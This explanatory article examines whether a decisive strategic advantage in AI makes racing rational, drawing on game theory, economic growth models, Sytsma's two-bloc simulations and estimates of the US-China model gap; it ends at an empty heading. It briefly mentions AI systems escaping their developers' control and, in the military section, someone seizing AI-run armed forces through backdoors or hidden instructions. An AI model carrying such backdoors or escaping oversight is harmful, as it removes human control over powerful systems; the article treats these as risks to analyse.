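# Does a winner-take-all threshold in AI make racing rational? Decisive advantage and consolation prizes

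## What is the argument that the first to build advanced AI takes everything?

In an AI race, companies or states develop artificial intelligence (AI) faster and at greater risk than they otherwise would, because each wants to arrive before a rival. Coming second in a technological race is usually bearable, because the second company to sell a useful product still finds customers. Some people expect advanced AI to be an exception. They think whoever first reaches a certain level of capability will gain control of the world and leave rivals little or nothing. A developer who believes in this winner-take-all threshold has a reason to hurry even when hurrying is very dangerous.

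Proponents of the argument usually have superintelligence in mind, meaning AI that far outperforms people at nearly every intellectual task. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is the milestone before it, when AI can do most such tasks about as well as capable humans. The contestants are usually the United States and China, though the same reasoning applies to rival companies. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, quote President Donald Trump's version of the belief, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and argue that a race based on it would endanger everyone, including the winner.

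### A decisive advantage and an ordinary lead

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom named the prize a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning a lead in technology and other resources large enough for a project "to achieve complete world domination". Dan Wang, who writes about Chinese technology, says that Silicon Valley's views on AI made more sense to him once he learned the term (quoted by Sam Roggeveen in the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*). Advocates of racing seldom use the term themselves. Mateusz, who wrote a critique of racing at the research group Convergence Analysis, finds that they write of "robust military superiority" or "decisive economic and military advantage" instead, and takes these phrases to mean the same thing.

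Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in June 2024 that a lead in superintelligence would be unlike most other leads. In *The free world must prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he wrote that a country that falls behind in stealth aircraft or hypersonic missiles can make up for it with strength elsewhere, so the balance of power holds. But whoever has superintelligence would "wield complete dominance over those who don't."

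The bar for dominance is high, and it depends on which rivals one faces and what weapons they have. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology good enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 might be no use for that today. Domination may also be much harder than destruction. Two nuclear powers, for example, can destroy each other without either being able to tell the other what to do.

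Aschenbrenner's model of a decisive lead is the 1991 Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition with perhaps 20 to 30 years' advantage in military technology destroyed the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 dead, against 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis. Mateusz argues that being far stronger is not enough, citing Vietnam, Afghanistan and the later war in Iraq, where the United States failed to secure the political outcomes it had fought for. These examples are consistent, because destroying an army takes a smaller lead than governing the people it defended, at least for a victor that cares how many of them it kills. The size of a decisive lead therefore depends partly on how the winner is willing to use it.

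### The argument step by step

Laid out in full, the case for racing has five premises.

1. There is a level of AI capability that would give its sole possessor a decisive strategic advantage.
2. The first developer to reach that level gains control before any rival arrives.
3. For each developer, winning is worth far more than coming second.
4. Racing raises a developer's chance of winning.
5. The added danger costs the developer less than the added chance of winning is worth.

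Aschenbrenner's chapter joins up nearly all of these premises. He expected superintelligence to do the work of a billion tireless scientists and engineers, who would fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. A lead of one to three years would then be as decisive as the coalition's lead over Iraq, even against a rival with nuclear weapons. If AI systems improved their successors quickly enough, a lead of months might be enough. He also argued that the United States could lose its lead, because China could build power stations and data centres faster and could steal the key algorithms from poorly guarded American laboratories.

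He also argued against relying on a treaty. The arms control agreements of the 1980s left the United States and the Soviet Union with thousands of warheads each, so either side would have gained little by secretly building some more. If a few months' lead in AI settled everything, neither side could risk trusting the other, because the one that cheated would gain everything.

Aschenbrenner's reasoning about danger is less obvious. He took the risk of losing control of superintelligent AI seriously, and he wanted a big lead partly for that reason. A country two years ahead can spend six months making its systems safe, but a country two months ahead can't do that without losing its lead. If that is right, going faster now reduces the danger later, and the last premise becomes easy to accept. The weak point is that the rival can respond. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue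 that a well-informed China facing permanent defeat would have reason to attack the American project or steal from it. They think China would hold off from attacking if it believed it could still win, but that means a close race with no safety margin.

The argument can start from ambition or from defense. An ambitious developer wants to control the world, either because it expects to run it well or simply because it wants to run it. The defensive motive is to stop somebody worse from winning. Aschenbrenner's case is mostly defensive. He feared a dictator whose robot soldiers and police would never mutiny, and whose rule might therefore never end. Katzke and Futerman focus on answering the defensive version, and assume that states put their own survival first.

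If the rival stops, a defensive racer no longer has a reason to continue, while an ambitious one can go on unopposed. In practice, writers shift from one motive to the other. Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to use its lead to enforce safety norms on the rest of the world, and to offer China a deal only once American victory was clear. The deal would include non-interference in China's affairs and a share of the benefits. Chinese officials reading that chapter would have had trouble telling whether the motive was defensive or ambitious.

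### Weighing the prize against the danger

Whatever its motive, a developer decides whether to race by comparing the possible outcomes. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three: the developer wins safely, it loses safely (a rival builds advanced AI first and keeps it under control), or a catastrophe ruins both.

Let W be what a safe win is worth to the developer and L what a safe loss is worth. L is the consolation prize, and W − L is the prize gap. Let D be the value of the shared catastrophe. If racing raises the chance of a safe win by p and the chance of catastrophe by q, racing pays when

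p × (W − L) > q × (L − D)

Racing is rational if the gain in the chance of winning, times the prize gap, exceeds the added expected harm from catastrophe. Compared with a safe loss, winning is worth W − L more and catastrophe is worth L − D less.

Suppose a laboratory values winning safely at 100, a safe loss at 20 and catastrophe at 0. If it holds back, it has a 30% chance of a safe win, a 65% chance of a safe loss and a 5% chance of catastrophe. If it races, the chances are 50%, 35% and 15%. Compared with a safe loss, the extra chance of winning adds 0.20 × 80 = 16 and the extra risk of catastrophe subtracts 0.10 × 20 = 2, so by its own values the laboratory should race, even though racing triples the risk of catastrophe. If it instead values catastrophe at −200, because it thinks human extinction is much worse than defeat, the extra risk subtracts 0.10 × 220 = 22, and it should hold back.

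The two cases differ only in how much worse the laboratory considers a catastrophe than losing. Much of the disagreement over racing is about that quantity. A developer that considers defeat as bad as extinction has a zero on the right-hand side, so it should race whenever racing raises its chance of a safe win at all. In Katzke and Futerman's example of such a developer, the United States believes that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control of it, with human survival at stake, and that refraining carries a 20% risk that China will build one. It considers Chinese dominance and loss of control equally bad, so it builds because that is the smaller risk. Roussel and colleagues object to fixing the values this way, and their own model allows catastrophe to be worse than subordination to a rival.

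Even a player who fears defeat as much as extinction has a reason to take some precautions, because a win has value only if it is safe. The reading-group notes *Superintelligence 28* remark, of Bostrom's account of the race, that a team that takes no precautions may be racing to take over a worthless world.

### Two games

The test treats the rival's behaviour as fixed, but the rival is making the same calculation. Game theory is the mathematics of choices that depend on each other in this way. A payoff is a number that measures how much a player values an outcome. A player's best response is the choice that gives it the highest payoff, given what the other player does. An equilibrium is a set of choices in which every player is making a best response, so no player gains by changing only their own choice.

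A game can have more than one equilibrium, or stable outcome, and stability alone does not determine which one the players will reach. Roussel and colleagues give the example of two friends who prefer different coffee shops but would rather be together than apart. Both going to the first shop is an equilibrium, and so is both going to the second.

In a prisoner's dilemma there is only one. The table shows A's payoff first and B's second.

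| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is A's best response either way, and the same is true for B. So both race and get 1 each, though each would have got 3 if both had held back. Talking does not help, because each would break an agreement to hold back even if it were certain that the other would keep it.

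A small change to the payoffs turns the game into a trust dilemma, which game theorists also call a stag hunt or a coordination game. Racing against a rival that has stopped is now worth 3, and mutual restraint is worth 4.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

A does best to match B, whether B holds back or races. There are two equilibria, one where both hold back and one where both race, and fear that the other will race is enough to produce the worse one. With these payoffs, A should hold back only if it thinks B is more than 50% likely to do the same. Evidence about what B is doing can therefore decide A's choice, though it would make no difference in the prisoner's dilemma.

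Which table fits AI depends on whether a developer is better off racing both when its rival races and when its rival has stopped. If it is, and both sides would still prefer a joint halt to a joint race, the game is the prisoner's dilemma in the first table. Many critics of a moratorium on superintelligence see it that way, because they expect a state that stops alone to fall behind and one that continues alone to get ahead. Katzke and Futerman think the second table fits better. They argue that building superintelligence alone would still risk war, loss of control and a dangerous concentration of power at home, so a state that was sure of its rival's restraint would prefer not to build it. Their conclusion follows easily for a defensive racer. But an ambitious racer, which values sole victory far more than the status quo, may still face a prisoner's dilemma even after counting the same dangers.

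### How the premises can fail

Mateusz separates the case for racing into four claims, and accepting one does not require accepting the others. The claims are that an AI able to confer world domination is possible, that American domination would be good, that the United States can build such an AI soon enough to matter, and that racing for it remains the best bet once other countries have reacted. Mateusz complains that advocates of racing argue for the conclusion and leave these claims in the background.

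Wang is not an AI sceptic, but he doubts that the first to build superintelligence would have it to itself for long. Chinese laboratories follow closely behind American ones, and unless the advantage is decisive immediately, he sees no obvious reason why the United States would keep a monopoly on superintelligence when it could not keep one on the bomb. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano made a related point years earlier, in the comments on KatjaGrace's reading-group post *Superintelligence 7* (2014). He agreed with Bostrom that a very fast jump in capability could give one project a decisive advantage, especially if it took the world by surprise, but he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional without such a jump.

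The later premises are also open to doubt. A winner might gain complete control and then treat the losers generously, which would shrink the prize gap. Racing might not improve anyone's chances if spies carry each advance to the other side within weeks. Mateusz raises a worse possibility, that an AI could be powerful enough to wreck civilisation but unable to give the country that built it control of a functioning world. The AI would then be dangerous without offering the prize, but developers who believed in the prize would have raced anyway.

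## How could a lead in AI turn into control of the world?

A lead in AI would become control of the world only if something enlarged it or converted it into power over other people. The main candidates are AI that improves AI, weapons that disarm rivals, and economic growth that outpaces everyone else's. Building the first AGI would not be enough by itself. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) lists "not much" among the possible outcomes, with AI progress hitting bottlenecks, competitors soon catching up, and governments adapting without much trouble.

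*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls the belief in a decisive lead the "dominance doctrine". In its usual form, the leader becomes strong enough to shut down every other AI programme by force or threat. The doctrine also depends on the leader staying in control of its own AI. Someone who accepts the rest of the doctrine but doubts that the leader can keep control will expect human extinction or permanent disempowerment, no matter which country leads.

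### AI that speeds up AI research

The research route begins when AI systems can do most of the work of improving AI, so human researchers no longer set the pace. Better systems then do better research, which produces still better systems, and progress may accelerate sharply in what writers call an intelligence explosion. Chips and electricity could still run short, but people who expect an explosion think AI would ease those shortages too, for example by designing faster chips. Aschenbrenner thought a lead of months might be enough because AI could go from roughly human-level to far superhuman in that time.

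Part of this is already happening. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) describes AI as increasingly integral to research at the leading AI companies. Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (May 2026) reported that humans were still involved but design cycles were getting shorter. It also cited a 2025 survey in which 23 of 25 AI experts said that automating AI research could lead to an intelligence explosion.

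The experts said only that this could happen, and a serious obstacle is that new ideas tend to get harder to find. If each advance takes twice as much research as the one before, a research force that doubles with each advance only keeps the pace steady. The growth model in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* has two feedback loops that can offset this difficulty. Advances in one field make research in other fields more productive, and higher output funds more research. Automating research does not guarantee explosive growth, which depends on how strong these loops are.

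The leader must also stop rivals from using the AI it has built. *Parker Whitfill's Quick takes* describes a scenario in which OpenAI uses GPT-6 to train GPT-7, and GPT-7 to train GPT-8. A fast follower could then use GPT-8 to train GPT-9 and take the lead without paying to develop the generations in between. Commenters suggested that OpenAI could keep its best models for internal use and sell weaker or narrower ones, though theft would defeat that plan. The research route therefore suits a developer that doesn't need the revenue from selling its best model.

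### Whether gradual progress would be enough

A project might gain a decisive advantage without an intelligence explosion. Christiano doubted that one project would suddenly leap ahead, and expected a future "like the Industrial Revolution but 10x-100x faster". In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) accepted that picture for the sake of argument. He still saw at least a 30% chance that a single project would become able to take over the world.

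Kokotajlo started from military history. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and fighter planes in a dogfight against planes from 30 years earlier would be limited only by their ammunition. He judged that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest state could have conquered the world as it had been 30 years before. None did, because none was ever 30 years ahead of the others. But if progress runs 10 to 100 times faster, 30 years of it takes between four months and three years, and leads of that length are fairly common in technology.

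The leader would have to keep its lead for a few years, and Kokotajlo thought it could by hoarding its discoveries. AI companies can run on investors' money for years, and he expected leaks and spying to continue at about their current rate while research sped up. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still took four years longer than the United States to make a bomb. England failed to keep its early industrial technology at home, but far more leaks from a whole economy than from a single project.

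Some of his arithmetic was too generous. In his illustrative scenario, the leader's margin shrinks to six months, which he equated with 15 to 150 years of progress during the Industrial Revolution. With a speed-up of 10 to 100 times, six months equals 5 to 50 years of progress, and reaching his 30-year mark requires a speed-up of at least 60 times.

Kokotajlo later found a worse mistake himself. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he wrote that his "original argument was wrong" because he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose the world discovers 100 useful ideas a year and one project is three years ahead, so it has 300 ideas that nobody else has. If discovery speeds up to 1,000 ideas a year, those 300 ideas are a lead of less than four months. To have the equivalent of a 30-year lead at the old pace, the project would need 3,000 ideas, ten times as many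 as it has.

The leading project can still gain a decisive advantage if it makes its own discoveries. Kokotajlo compares two identical cars accelerating onto a highway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but the gap in time stays at three seconds. Similarly, a project that relies entirely on its own research can stay three years ahead as everything speeds up, and three years at the new pace is 3,000 ideas. But if 90% of its progress comes from public discoveries, which rivals can also use, its lead in time shrinks dramatically.

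Kokotajlo concluded that a decisive advantage becomes less likely the more widely progress is spread. He still thought a corporation doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain one. Christiano agreed that a major power could pull ahead and easily win a war, but he doubted a company could. Kokotajlo replied that a company would not have to fight its government if it could gain control from within, using advanced AI to make its lobbying and activism far more effective.

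### Disarming rivals

On the military route, the leader uses better AI to build better weapons. Amadori and colleagues collect commonly cited examples from Aschenbrenner and from researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, including new weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks that disable an enemy's ability to retaliate, huge swarms of coordinated drones, and "fog-of-war machines" that make battlefield information untrustworthy. The leader could also take over an existing army. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) warn in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that if AI systems run the armed forces, someone could seize control of those forces through backdoors or hidden instructions in the AI.

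Weapons like these might be enough against a country without nuclear arms. Against a nuclear power, the leader also has to overcome the threat of retaliation. It must find submarines and mobile launchers, which are designed to be hard to find, destroy nearly all of them before they fire, and shoot down any missiles the survivors launch. For the last step, Aschenbrenner proposes robot factories that build thousands of interceptors for every opposing missile.

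This standard is hard to meet. If 200 warheads survive the first strike and the leader's defences stop 99% of them, two still get through on average. Aschenbrenner expects the leader to win "without taking significant casualties", so 99% would not be good enough. Rendall and colleagues report that the political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could thwart such a plan, and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. They add that people guessing whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas pondering how humans might defeat them. That is a reason to distrust confident answers either way, but a government considering a first strike would need to be very confident, and it could not rehearse the attack.

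How long the lead must last depends on how much of the work is physical. Software takes little time to copy, so a cyberattack could come soon after the AI capable of it. Interceptors, undersea sensors and drones have to be built in factories. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) cites work by Ding and Dafoe, who studied earlier general-purpose technologies and thought advances in AI were unlikely to turn quickly into military dominance. On this view, military strength comes mainly from having large numbers of the most important weapons. A laboratory six months ahead in algorithms would then have to stay ahead through years of procurement and production.

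MacAskill and Moorhouse think that period could be shorter. If robots can build factories and more robots, even a company at the technological frontier might build an automated army from scratch very quickly. In that case, taking control by military force would depend on how fast the leader's industry can grow.

### Outgrowing everyone else

The leader in AI might gain control just by growing fast enough. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson asks whether the leading country could grow until it produced nearly all the world's output, without attacking anyone or breaking international norms.

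Ordinary growth does not have this effect. If one economy is eight times the size of another and both grow at the same percentage rate, the ratio stays at eight. Davidson expects AGI to change this, because a country could invest its output in making more AI and robot workers, who would produce more output to invest. Growth would become superexponential, which means that the growth rate itself keeps rising. Davidson illustrates it with the equation

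Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is an economy's starting size, t is time and k is a constant. The equation makes an economy's growth rate proportional to its size, so the bigger economy grows faster. Suppose country A starts at 100 and is growing at 5% a year, while country B starts at 50 and is growing at 2.5%. A is three times B's size after 10 years, 11 times after 18 years and 21 times after 19. The equation gives A infinite output in year 20, so it can only describe the period before some physical limit applies.

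A leader can pull further ahead in output even if its lead in time stays the same. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine two groups on the same superexponential curve, with one further along it. If output grows as e to the power t², a follower that is always one year behind has about a twentieth of the leader's output in year 2 and about an eight-thousandth in year 5.

Davidson acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth much. Countries have recently doubled their output about every 30 years, and the argument holds only if they eventually double it every couple of years or faster.

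Trade raises the bar further. The United States produces about 25% of world output. If it tried to pull away alone, the other 75% could trade among themselves and outgrow it. A country or trading bloc therefore needs more than half of world output to begin with. The United States and its allies already have that much together. Davidson thinks the United States might reach it alone, since Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would take the American share to about 70%. (The ratio of American output to everyone else's is now about 1 to 3, and multiplying it by eight gives 8 to 3, or 73% of the total.)

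The leader must also be willing to become poorer for a while, because no country can make advanced chips by itself and a sudden end to trade would hurt everyone. In Davidson's example, output falls to a third everywhere, so the leader keeps the same share of world output and could still become dominant. If economies were doubling every year, the leader would recover the lost output quickly.

Davidson is least sure that the leader could keep its technology from spreading. Ordinary business would tend to spread it, even without any spying. AI earns the most when it can work with factories, machines and people, and most of those are outside the United States. American AI might therefore teach German workers to build robots in German factories, and those robots would build more robots in Germany. Stopping such sales would take a large, well-coordinated government effort. Davidson thinks this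 effort is most likely to come from an American-led bloc trying to outgrow authoritarian countries economically, or from a small group that has seized power in a coup.

A victorious bloc might also split. If 51 of 100 equally rich people can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of those 51 can then outgrow the other 25, and anyone who foresees this may refuse to take part. Davidson thinks a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and that a national government could stop part of its own economy from breaking away.

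Even an economy with 90% of world output might lose its lead, because it would stop growing when it reached the limits of technology, and others could then catch up. Davidson suggests it could make its lead permanent by claiming resources in space while still ahead, since less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth. It is unclear whether this would also enlarge the lead, because a country with 60% of world output might get only 60% of the new resources.

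A single company would find it much harder to outgrow the rest of the world. Davidson imagines one that has a monopoly on the best AI and $1 trillion of physical capital, when the rest of the world has about $400 trillion. If its monopoly lasted another nine months, its capital would have to double every month, reaching $512 trillion, to overtake everyone else's. He expected capital to double only about once a year just after AGI. He later decided that this was the wrong starting point, because a company might first have an intelligence explosion in software and then use far better AI to build physical capital.

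The head start needed depends on how fast all this happens. A commenter on LessWrong's copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* thinks even a small nation could do it with a sizeable head start in the intelligence explosion ("Years definitely, months maybe"), if nobody attacked or blockaded it.

### RAND's model of a lead that feeds itself

Davidson's curves show what happens if growth feeds on itself, but not how strong the feedback has to be. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) addresses that question with a model of two competing blocs, a leader and a follower. Sytsma, an economist at RAND, defines a decisive economic advantage as an early lead that keeps widening by itself until the follower can't feasibly restore the balance in time to matter. The leader may or may not be able to turn its wealth into military or political control.

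The model follows four gaps between the blocs:

- The technology gap, Δx, is the difference in how good their AI is.
- The deployment gap, Δz, is the difference in how much productive work AI does in each economy.
- The hardware gap, Δh, is the difference in chips, data centres and energy supply for running AI.
- The capital gap, Δκ, is the difference in other productive assets per person.

All four are on a logarithmic scale, where 0 means equality and 4.6 means a hundredfold difference. They combine into an income gap, Δy:

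Δy = 0.3Δκ + 0.7(Δx + Δz)

The leader begins with a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months. Once that has faded, the gaps act on one another. While there is plenty of hardware, the technology and deployment gaps change at these rates:

rate of change of Δx = λxΔx + βΔz

rate of change of Δz = ρΔx + λzΔz

Here λx and λz are the rates at which each gap grows or shrinks on its own. A negative value means the gap shrinks as the follower copies the leader and catches up. With λx at −0.14, for example, the technology gap halves in about five years. β is how much wider use of AI in the leader's economy improves its AI, and ρ is how strongly improvements in its AI widen that use.

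If λx is positive, the technology gap widens by itself, which is how Sytsma represents an intelligence explosion. But the gaps can also widen when λx and λz are both negative, provided that

βρ > λxλz

Sytsma calls this loop the development flywheel. Use improves the technology, and better technology spreads use, faster than imitation and catching up can close the two gaps. Dividing the left side by the right roughly gives the factor by which a lead grows in one trip around the loop. In one of Sytsma's illustrative cases, β = 0.2, ρ = 0.4, and λx and λz are both −0.15. The left side is 0.08 and the right side is 0.0225, so the lead grows to about 3.6 times its original size.

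Yet Sytsma calls this case the "stable gap", because the leader runs short of hardware. A country cannot run more AI than its chips and power supply allow. When deployment reaches that limit, the hardware gap determines how much the leader learns from using AI, so βΔh replaces βΔz in the first equation. The hardware gap in turn depends on income:

rate of change of Δh = λhΔh + μΔy

λh is how the hardware gap changes when left alone, and μ is how strongly extra income turns into extra hardware. If investment adjusts quickly, the leader now pulls away when

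βμ > λx(λh + μ)

The left side is the strength of a longer loop, in which income buys hardware, hardware allows wider use, use improves the AI, and better AI raises income. The right side is the rate at which the technology lead fades, times the rate at which the hardware lead fades after reinvestment has made up part of the loss. In the stable-gap case, λh is −0.15 and μ is 0.05, so the left side is 0.010 and the right side is 0.015. A lead therefore comes back at two-thirds of its size and gradually disappears. If μ were 0.08, the two sides would be 0.016 and 0.0105, and the lead would grow. The hardware shortage would then protect the leader, because the poorer follower could not afford to build the hardware it lacked. Sytsma calls this a hardware moat.

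### What the simulations found

Nobody knows the true values of these quantities, so Sytsma drew them at random from wide ranges and ran 4,000 simulations, each covering 20 years. Investment responds quickly to higher productivity in half of the simulations ("fast capital") and slowly in the other half.

| Head start | Gaps close, fast capital | Gaps close, slow capital | 100-fold income gap, fast capital | 100-fold income gap, slow capital |
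|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20.4% | 23.6% | 45.8% | 38.8% |
| 6 months | 20.2% | 22.2% | 52.8% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | 20.6% | 20.0% | 56.6% | 45.6% |
| 24 months | 21.6% | 20.2% | 62.0% | 58.4% |

The gaps close in about 20% of runs, however long the head start is. A longer head start and faster investment mainly affect how far the leader gets within 20 years. At the top of Sytsma's range, even a two-year head start makes the leader's technology about seven times as good as the follower's.

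To become 100 times as rich as the follower in 20 years, the leader has to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster. In the runs where the gaps widen but do not get that far, the leader ends up only about 30% richer on average, far short of world domination.

Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942 (96%) had self-reinforcing AI progress (a positive λx). Another 80 reached it through the hardware loop and only two through the flywheel alone, partly because hardware soon limits the growth of deployment.

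These percentages depend on the ranges Sytsma chose, so they are not probabilities. He drew λx evenly from between −0.30 and 0.50, so about five-eighths of the runs had self-reinforcing AI progress by construction. His other ranges also favour the flywheel, because βρ averages 0.25, while λxλz can never exceed 0.108 when λx and λz are both negative. Someone who thought an intelligence explosion unlikely would choose a different range for λx and get far fewer runaway leads from the same equations.

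The upper limit of 0.50 is partly a guess. Sytsma starts with an estimate that automated research would make AI software improve about four times as fast. He then assumes that half of software progress counts towards the overall quality of technology, and that a quarter of the resulting advantage stays with the leader. The evidence he cites supports the first assumption but not the second, and halving either fraction would halve the limit.

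The model also simplifies the world a great deal. It assumes that AGI is a perfect substitute for human labour, that there are only two blocs, and that catching up gets no easier as the gap widens. Sytsma notes that if catching up did get easier, the leader might end up with a very large lead that stopped growing. He also assumes that AI never escapes its owners' control, so his results can help a government estimate the prize gap, but not the risk of catastrophe it would take by hurrying.

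Sytsma also tested what a follower could do once the leader was five times as rich. Strong measures to slow the leader's research and hardware expansion prevented a hundredfold gap in 93% of the cases without self-reinforcing AI progress, but only 12% of the cases with it. Acting earlier generally helped more than acting more forcefully.

The model's main lesson is that dominance may come from feedback, without anyone crossing a decisive level of capability. The same lead in technology can fade or grow, depending on how quickly rivals copy it, how much the leader learns from using its AI, and how much income it reinvests in hardware. A country could build AGI first and still be overtaken by a rival that has slightly worse AI but uses it more widely and builds more data centres. Sytsma suggests in a shorter essay, also titled *Decisive Economic Advantage*, that China might be able to do this.

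Self-reinforcing AI progress also takes time to produce a large lead. The same essay gives a median of about 10 years to reach a hundredfold gap with such progress and about 14.5 years without it, although the fastest runs took only about three. If these estimates are roughly right, a developer that reaches AGI a few months before its rivals has not yet won, and what happens in the following years matters more than who was first.

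## Could rivals catch up with the leader, or stop it?

A developer that crosses a winner-take-all threshold still needs time to turn its AI into control of the world. Rivals could use that time to catch up or to try to wreck the project. Either possibility makes crossing the threshold first less valuable. The threat of attack also makes racing more dangerous, because the leading projects are in countries with nuclear weapons.

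### How far behind the followers are

An AI model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who has them and enough chips can run the model. The leading American companies keep their weights secret, while Chinese companies often publish theirs. The best open-weight models are now Chinese, so the gap between closed and open-weight models is a reasonable estimate of the two countries' gap in AI.

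Analysts measure the gap between the leader and its rivals in points or in time, and it looks wide in points. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported in late November 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests, while the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47.

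The same gap can look narrow when measured in time. The engineer Sebastian Raschka compares the date a company published a model's weights with the release date of the first public closed model that scored at least as high. He uses a frozen version of an Artificial Analysis index, so changes in the tests can't distort the result. By his method, which HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* describes, Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind. Most of the other open-weight models he checked were two to six months behind.

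Several research bodies publish their own estimates. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one capabilities index. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) runs its own suite of tests, and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has tracked AI models' hacking ability since 2023. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* also covers hacking.

| Source | Comparison | Period | Follower's lag |
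|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | American and Chinese models, general ability | 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average (range 4 to 14) |
| Epoch AI | Closed and open-weight models, general ability | Early 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | American frontier and DeepSeek V4 Pro, general ability | April 2026 | About 8 months |
| UK AISI | Closed and open-weight models, hacking | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
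| Barry | Closed and open-weight models, hacking | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Tom's Hardware | American and Chinese models, general ability | November 2026 | Up to 9 months |

Part of the disagreement comes from measuring the gap in different units. The four-month lag in early 2026 corresponded to a gap of 8 index points. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024, and at that rate 8 points is nearly seven months of progress. Percentages are even harder to convert into time. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* compares scores of 81.1 and 83.4 on one benchmark, and converting that difference into months requires knowing how hard the last few points are to get.

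The true gap may also be larger than the public one. American companies tend to hold finished models for months before release, while the Chinese company Z.ai probably takes days, according to Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*. Comparing released models therefore makes the followers look closer than they are. *How far behind are open models* finds that open models are almost twice as far behind on private benchmarks, which companies can't train towards, as on public ones. An apparent gap of six months might therefore be close to a year.

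The gap is wider still on some tasks with military uses. In July 2026, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* tested Kimi K3 on a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. In a separate test of breaking into browser software, the American models gained the ability to run arbitrary code in 20 of 41 cases on average, while Kimi K3 did so in none.

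In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington who wanted a bigger lead over China before slowing down whether a lead of this size was enough. None of them had a clear answer, and she concluded from the policies on offer that they simply wanted the largest lead possible. Aschenbrenner said a lead of one to three years would be enough, or months if AI research became automated. The present lead is shorter than one to three years on nearly every measure, so the case for a decisive advantage depends heavily on AI research becoming automated.

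### How followers catch up

The cheapest way to catch up is distillation. The follower sends the leader's model many questions and trains its own model on the answers, which contain much of what the leader paid to discover. Many people in the industry credit distillation with much of China's progress, though several Chinese laboratories deny it. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic has strengthened its defences against distillation, and that hiding a model's step-by-step reasoning also makes distillation harder. The Tom's Hardware estimate of a nine-month gap assumes that these measures work.

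Distillation can copy only what the original model outputs. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests this as a reason for Kimi K3's poor results in hacking. The American models were tested with their safeguards switched off, but the versions on sale refuse many hacking requests, so a company copying their answers would collect few examples of hacking.

Rivals could still wipe out the leader's advantage in models overnight with one successful theft of its weights. *Against racing to AGI* cites a scale of five security levels, where a company at the top level can keep out the highest-priority operations of the best-resourced states. Most experts place AI companies at level two or three, and moving up to four or five would take far longer than a few months.

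Theft would not wipe out a lead in chips. Qian argues that a lack of advanced chips and memory holds China back, and that its abundant electricity can't make up for this. The shortage matters a good deal if the power of superintelligence comes from running huge numbers of copies. A thief with a tenth of the leader's chips can run only a tenth as many artificial scientists, even though each one is just as clever.

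The last method is to make the same discoveries independently. Laboratories in both countries train their models largely on the same internet data, and a rival that sees a new ability in another laboratory's product knows that it is worth looking for. *Against racing to AGI* cites an argument by Miles Brundage and Grace Werner that scaling up computing power and data brings diminishing returns. If so, the leader has to spend more and more on each step forward, while the followers can take the earlier, cheaper steps. Researchers who move between the countries carry fewer secrets than one might think. Of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025, according to Qian.

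The number of followers matters as well as their quality. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three American frontier companies with a changing group of dozens in China. If each of 12 followers had an independent 10% chance of finding some crucial method within a year, the chance that at least one would find it would be 1 − 0.9¹², or 72%. All 12 are short of the same chips, so their chances are not independent and the true figure is lower. But a leader planning to stay alone at the top still has to stay ahead of whichever rival gets luckiest, which may not be the one it is watching.

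### Whether any single step is decisive

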